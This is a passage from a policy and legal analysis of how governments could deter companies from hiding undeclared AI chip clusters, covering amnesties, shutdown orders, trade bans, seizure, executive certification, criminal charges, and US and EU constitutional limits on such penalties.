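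Account holders came forward when they had good reason to think that the authorities would soon have their names. Enforcement also mattered in *Amazing Grace* (1990), a laboratory experiment by the economists James Alm, Michael McKee and William Beck. Participants paid less tax after an amnesty alone, but paid more if stricter enforcement accompanied it. A government opening a register should therefore announce the date on which it will receive chip sellers' records, and end the amnesty just before then. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the amnesty would have to fit within the 120 days each state has to compile its first register.

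Companies must also believe there will be no second amnesty. Indonesia held a large tax amnesty in 2016 and 2017, then opened another disclosure programme in 2022. If the illustrative firm thought there was a 50% chance of a free amnesty before anyone found its cluster, its expected penalty would fall from $400 million to $200 million, and hiding the cluster would be profitable again.

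## Orders, seizure and managers' liability, and the legal limits on all penalties

Some owners will ignore any amnesty, and the fine needed to deter them may be more than they can pay. At a 2% chance of detection, deterring the illustrative firm would take a fine of $20 billion. An authority can therefore also order a company to declare its cluster or switch it off. It can restrict the company's business, seize its chips and hold its managers personally liable. Constitutions and human rights law limit these sanctions as well as fines.

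### Orders to declare or switch off

American chemical weapons law already allows courts to order a company to file a missing declaration. A similar order for computing clusters should cover more than the site that officials have found. If the company had to list, under oath, every AI chip it controls, prosecutors could charge whoever signed a list that left out a second cluster.

An order to switch off a cluster costs the company money every day. At $2 per chip per hour, the firm's 128,000 chips would rent for about $6.1 million a day, so a 65-day shutdown would cancel the $400 million the firm gained by hiding the cluster for a year. But the authority can switch off only the clusters it finds, so at a 10% chance of detection, the shutdown would have to last about 650 days to deter the firm without other penalties.

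A long shutdown would also hurt customers who rent computing power and know nothing about the missing declaration. The act could give them time to move their work while inspectors watched. After the shutdown, inspectors would have to seal the power supply or keep reading the meter, because a company can restart idle chips quickly.

### Trade bans, public contracts and monitors

BIS can issue a denial order, which bars a company from exporting American goods and bars others from exporting such goods to it. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) notes that the settlement included a three-year denial order, which BIS suspended. Applied Materials keeps its export rights unless it breaks the settlement's terms, which include two internal audits. A suspended order costs a company nothing while it complies, but exposes it to a much larger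 loss than another fine would.

In April 2018, BIS activated a suspended seven-year ban on ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, because ZTE had lied about disciplining employees involved in illegal exports. The company depended on American chips and stopped its main operations within weeks, which threatened its survival. President Trump then intervened, and BIS lifted the ban in July in exchange for $1 billion, another $400 million in escrow, a new board and ten years of outside monitoring. A large AI company might also expect the government to lift a ban that threatened its survival.

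A ban on buying chips would probably hurt an AI developer more than a ban on exports. An implementing act could forbid sellers to supply a company that had wilfully hidden a cluster. Chemical weapons law is a poor model for this, because under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 719* a company can lose its export rights after a conviction for a chemical weapons offence, but not for failing to file a declaration.

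Governments can also stop buying from an offender. American agencies can exclude a company from federal contracts, generally for up to three years. If the illustrative firm earned 5% of its turnover from such contracts, it would lose $7.5 billion in sales over three years, or $1.5 billion in profit at a 20% margin. A company without government customers would lose nothing, and a government that relied on the firm's models might make an exception.

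An outside monitor makes a second violation easier to detect. The company pays an independent expert to check its purchases and sites for several years and report to the authority. If this raised the chance of detecting another hidden cluster from 10% to 80%, the penalty needed to deter the company would fall from $4 billion to $500 million. The monitor would need suppliers' records too, since the company could keep a hidden site out of its own files.

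### Seizing the chips

Seizure ends the secret use of a cluster and lets the authority move the chips to a declared site. Seizure also works against a subsidiary that owns nothing else. The threat of it deters the illustrative firm when the probability of detection is above 10% if the cluster is still worth the $4 billion it cost, or above 20% if the chips have lost half their value.

Loans weaken this threat. Suppose the firm's subsidiary borrowed $3 billion against the chips, and the lender didn't know about the missing declaration. A rule protecting innocent owners and lenders would probably preserve the lender's claim, so the firm would lose only $1 billion. The act could instead protect only lenders that had asked for proof of a declaration, which would give them a reason to check.

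### An officer who certifies each declaration

Fines and seizure may barely affect the manager who hid the cluster. American law addresses a similar problem in accounting through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must certify each quarterly and annual report and take responsibility for the company's internal controls. Knowingly certifying a false report carries up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the false certification is wilful, the maximums rise to 20 years and $5 million.

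A cluster law could require the chief executive to certify every quarter that the company has checked its subsidiaries' records and declared every cluster above the threshold. An executive who signed without checking could not easily blame an undeclared cluster on a misunderstanding between departments.

It is hard to tell how much certification changed behaviour in accounting. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys compared company accounts from before and after the act in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008). Managers increasingly used accounting estimates to manipulate profits until 2002. After that they did so less, but manipulated profits more through business decisions, such as cutting discretionary spending. Executives who had to certify clusters might similarly stop hiding chips but instead split them into groups just below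 the threshold. The study can't isolate the effect of certification, because the act changed auditing at the same time and the scandals had already made companies more cautious.

Other researchers looked at share prices in 2002, when the SEC first ordered the heads of large companies to certify their accounts. In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found no measurable market reaction. Beverly Hirtle's *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (2006) found that shares in bank holding companies rose when their chief executives certified the accounts. Investors may have learned more from a banker's signature because banks' accounts are harder for outsiders to judge. Neither result shows directly whether managers became more truthful.

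Executives who certify false accounts can still be acquitted. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under the certification rule. A former finance chief, Weston Smith, pleaded guilty to certifying false accounts, but Scrushy blamed subordinates for the fraud and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

Critics object that certification shifts blame to compliance staff. A chief executive can ask each department to sign a similar statement first and then point to those signatures if something is wrong. Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026) reports that compliance staff responsible for the Applied Materials shipments lost their jobs as a condition of the settlement. A cluster law should therefore name an officer with authority over chip purchases. Subordinates' signatures could help prove that the officer had asked the right questions,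 but should not be a complete defence.

### Criminal charges against executives

A certifying officer may also be deceived. Yih-Shyan Liaw, the co-founder charged in the Super Micro Computer case in March 2026, was also a director and senior vice president. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants used the non-working servers to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team. If the allegations are true, an honest compliance officer could have certified the sales. The act should therefore also punish anyone who misleads the certifying officer.

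Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty, faces up to 20 years in prison on the export control charge and up to five years on each of two others. Prosecutors did not charge the company (CRN, *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*), although it had broken export rules before, in a case involving Iran (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*). Charging only the executive can spare employees and customers who did nothing wrong, but the company keeps any profit unless the authority recovers it separately.

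Prison can deter a manager whom a company fine would not affect. The executive with a $10 million bonus at stake expects to lose only $2 million in pay at a 10% chance of detection, so the threat of prison has to offset the other $8 million. Certain prison after detection would deter her if avoiding it was worth more than $80 million to her. If prosecutors convicted only a quarter of the executives whose clusters the authority found, that threshold would rise to $320 million. Some people would pay almost anything to stay out of prison, but a founder racing to build superhuman AI might not.

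Prosecutors must also catch the accused. When the charges against Liaw became public, a co-defendant who managed the company's Taiwan office was a fugitive.

### How large a penalty the courts will allow

The US Constitution's Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines. The most relevant precedent is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Customs inspectors found $357,144 in cash on Hosep Bajakajian and his family, who were flying to Cyprus. Taking the money abroad was legal, but he had wilfully failed to report it. A statute required him to forfeit all of it, but the Court ruled five to four that this would be unconstitutional.

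The Court held that a punitive forfeiture is excessive if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offence. The table applies the Court's main reasons to the seizure of the illustrative firm's cluster.

| What the Court considered | Bajakajian's cash | The undeclared cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Links to other crimes | None; he was taking lawful money to repay a lawful debt | None, unless the chips were smuggled or used for banned training |
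| The people the law was aimed at | Mainly money launderers, drug traffickers and tax evaders | Owners of large clusters, including this firm |
| The other penalties he faced | At most six months in prison and a $5,000 fine | Whatever the implementing act sets |
| Harm | The government would not have known that the money had left | Other states trust the register less, and nobody can check for banned training |

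The firm could argue that it had bought the chips legally and merely failed to file a form. That argument would be strongest if the act created only a register and carried a small ordinary fine. The forfeiture in *Bajakajian* was about 71 times the defendant's maximum fine under the sentencing guidelines. A $4 billion seizure would be more than 400,000 times the $9,624 penalty for failing to file a chemical weapons declaration.

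The government would have a better case under a treaty that limited training. The Court rejected the idea that the amount of cash measured the harm, since a drug dealer who hid $12,000 might do as much damage as Bajakajian. Computing power is more closely related to the danger, because a cluster ten times as large can finish a banned training run in roughly a tenth of the time.

The Court distinguished Bajakajian's punishment from traditional customs seizures, in which the government acted against the goods rather than their owner. Early American laws allowed penalties of twice the value of hidden goods, but these compensated the government for lost customs duties. A government loses no duties when a company hides legally bought chips. The Court also noted that a modern forfeiture counts as a fine if it is even partly a punishment, so calling the seizure a civil case against the chips might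 not exempt it from the limit on excessive fines.

A later ruling allows large penalties tied to the value of a hidden asset. In *United States v. Schwarzbaum* (2025), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down $300,000 in penalties for failing to report one bank account in three different years. The account had never held more than $16,000, and each year's penalty was more than six times its highest balance. The court upheld about $12.3 million in penalties for the defendant's other accounts, including several equal to half an account's balance. It reasoned that if penalties did not grow with the balance, people would have more reason to conceal larger accounts.

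A $4 billion penalty equal to the cluster's cost is much closer to the penalties the court upheld than to those it struck down. A $20 billion penalty would be five times the cost and at much greater risk of being struck down. The court also judged each violation separately, citing an earlier decision that evaluated a $150 daily fine without considering the $700,000 total. This approach could help a legislature that used daily penalties, since $11 million a day is less than 0.3% of the cluster's cost.

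Other American courts may disagree. The First Circuit held in 2022 that the ban on excessive fines does not apply to bank-account penalties. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision, which Justice Gorsuch criticised, according to JD Supra. In June 2026 the Eleventh Circuit sent a $2.3 million penalty back to a lower court to decide whether it was excessive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Excessiveness of CEO’s $2.3 Million Tax Penalty Must be Reviewed* (2026). The Institute for Justice (2026) is challenging a $437,564 penalty in the Ninth Circuit and argues that judges should not simply compare the fine with the hidden funds.

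The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also forbids penalties that are disproportionate to the offence. In *Chmielewski* (2015), the Court of Justice applied the general principle of proportionality to a man who had brought about €147,000 into Hungary without declaring it. Hungary had fined him 60% of the money, and the court found this disproportionate for a failure to declare. A fine at the same rate on the illustrative firm's cluster would be $2.4 billion. A European legislature could defend such a fine more easily if it showed why concealment itself was dangerous.

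### When a company can demand a jury

A court may strike down a penalty, even one of the right size, if the wrong body imposed it. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in cases like those that common-law courts traditionally heard. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud through its own judges. The Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) explains that the Court ruled this way mainly because such penalties are meant to punish. The charge also resembled common-law fraud. But the Court left an exception for "public rights", which has covered areas such as immigration and foreign commerce. It also did not overturn an older case that applied the exception to technical safety rules.

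Two years later, the Supreme Court upheld the procedure the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had used to fine AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million over customers' location data (*FCC v. AT&T, Inc*, 2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FCC's orders needed no jury because they did not oblige anyone to pay. The agency could not seize assets, charge interest or hold an unpaid fine against the company. To collect, the government would have to sue and prove its whole case to a jury.

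The chemical weapons procedure is more vulnerable, because an agency judge's penalty can become binding without a jury trial. A cluster law might still qualify for the public-rights exception, since a duty to count and declare chips has no obvious common-law equivalent. Appeals courts have let agencies penalise companies without a jury under detailed rules on shipping hazardous materials and running nursing homes. But the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, required a jury for penalties over unauthorised vapes because it compared the case to old claims against sellers of bad food or wine. Penalising a false declaration without a jury would be riskier than penalising a failure to file, because lying looks more like common-law fraud.

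Courts disagree about whether *Jarkesy* applies to penalties for missing bank-account reports. In September 2025 a Texas court applied it to a $1.02 million penalty against Sharnjeet Sagoo, according to K&L Gates' *Prosecutor Jury and Judge* (2025). The government appealed, and the Fifth Circuit later paused the briefing, according to an update in Federal Tax Procedure (2025). The Tax Court reached the opposite conclusion in December, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Tax Court Again Rejects Trial Requirement for FBAR Penalties* (2025). The Supreme Court may clarify the exception in *Sun Valley*, a pending case about an employer of foreign farm workers.

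Orders that involve no money may need a court too. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that the Federal Trade Commission could not use its own judges to ban allegedly deceptive advertising by the software company Intuit. A company could make the same argument against an agency's order to switch off its cluster, although failing to declare a cluster resembles common-law fraud less than deceptive advertising does.

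Copying the FCC's procedure would reduce the constitutional risk but slow enforcement. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) points out that contested fines now depend in practice on whether the Justice Department sues. The company can also profit from delay. If the illustrative firm earned 4% a year on the unpaid $4 billion, a three-year wait would bring it about $480 million, more than it gained by hiding the cluster.

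### Criminal protections and double punishment in Europe

European law generally lets an agency impose a large fine if a court can fully review it afterwards. In *Engel* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights set three criteria for deciding whether a sanction is criminal: its classification in national law, the nature of the offence and the severity of the possible penalty. A multi-billion-dollar fine meant to punish and deter would almost certainly count as criminal under this test, even if the act called it administrative.

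The company would then have rights such as the presumption of innocence, but the authority would not have to start the case in a criminal court. In *Menarini* (2011), the human rights court accepted a €6 million fine that Italy's competition authority had imposed, because Italian courts could review the facts and the amount of the fine. The AI Act likewise lets the EU's courts cancel, reduce or increase the Commission's fines on model providers.

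These rights may conflict with personal certification. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority cannot punish individuals for refusing to give answers that could expose them to a sanction of a criminal nature. An executive who had hidden a cluster might therefore refuse to certify a corrected declaration. Companies have a narrower right to silence, so the duty to file should stay with the company, which could choose another officer to sign.

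The EU Charter also forbids a second criminal punishment for the same offence, and the ban can apply to two administrative fines. Italy's consumer authority fined Volkswagen €5 million in 2016 over manipulated diesel emissions. Germany fined the company €1 billion in 2018, and the German fine became final first. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that EU law barred the Italian fine if the facts were the same and the two proceedings had not been sufficiently coordinated. In another case the smaller fine could easily become final first, so a company with a hidden cluster might try to settle quickly with a lenient country to block a larger fine elsewhere in the EU.

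The rule against double punishment is less of an obstacle in the United States. In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court let prosecutors charge bankers who had already paid civil penalties and accepted a ban from banking. An American authority could therefore usually fine a company or exclude it from contracts without preventing a later prosecution.

### What a drafter can do

The act should explain why concealing a cluster is dangerous, so that courts do not treat it as a paperwork offence. It should also cap penalties, even for wilful violations, at a multiple of the cluster's value. A multiple of ten could allow fines as disproportionate as those the Eleventh Circuit struck down. A multiple of three would still allow a $12 billion fine for the illustrative firm, enough to deter it if the chance of detection was above 3.3%.

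Instead of confiscating undeclared chips at once, officials could hold them until the company had filed a complete declaration and inspectors had counted the chips. Courts should find this easier to accept than permanent seizure, because its purpose is to make the register accurate. Confiscation could be the penalty for repeat offences and banned training.

An American act could let the company choose between an agency judge and a federal court with a jury. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that such a choice may satisfy the Seventh Amendment, and that Congress could give an agency the power to sue without depending on the Justice Department. The act should include that power even if agency judges hear most cases, because otherwise a single adverse ruling could leave the authority unable to collect any penalty. To discourage delay, the act could let the court,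 but not the agency, add interest when it sets the final amount.

European states could prevent competing fines by giving the country where the cluster is the first right to act, with a deadline after which another country could take over. If a second authority still had grounds to fine the company, it should subtract what the company had already paid.
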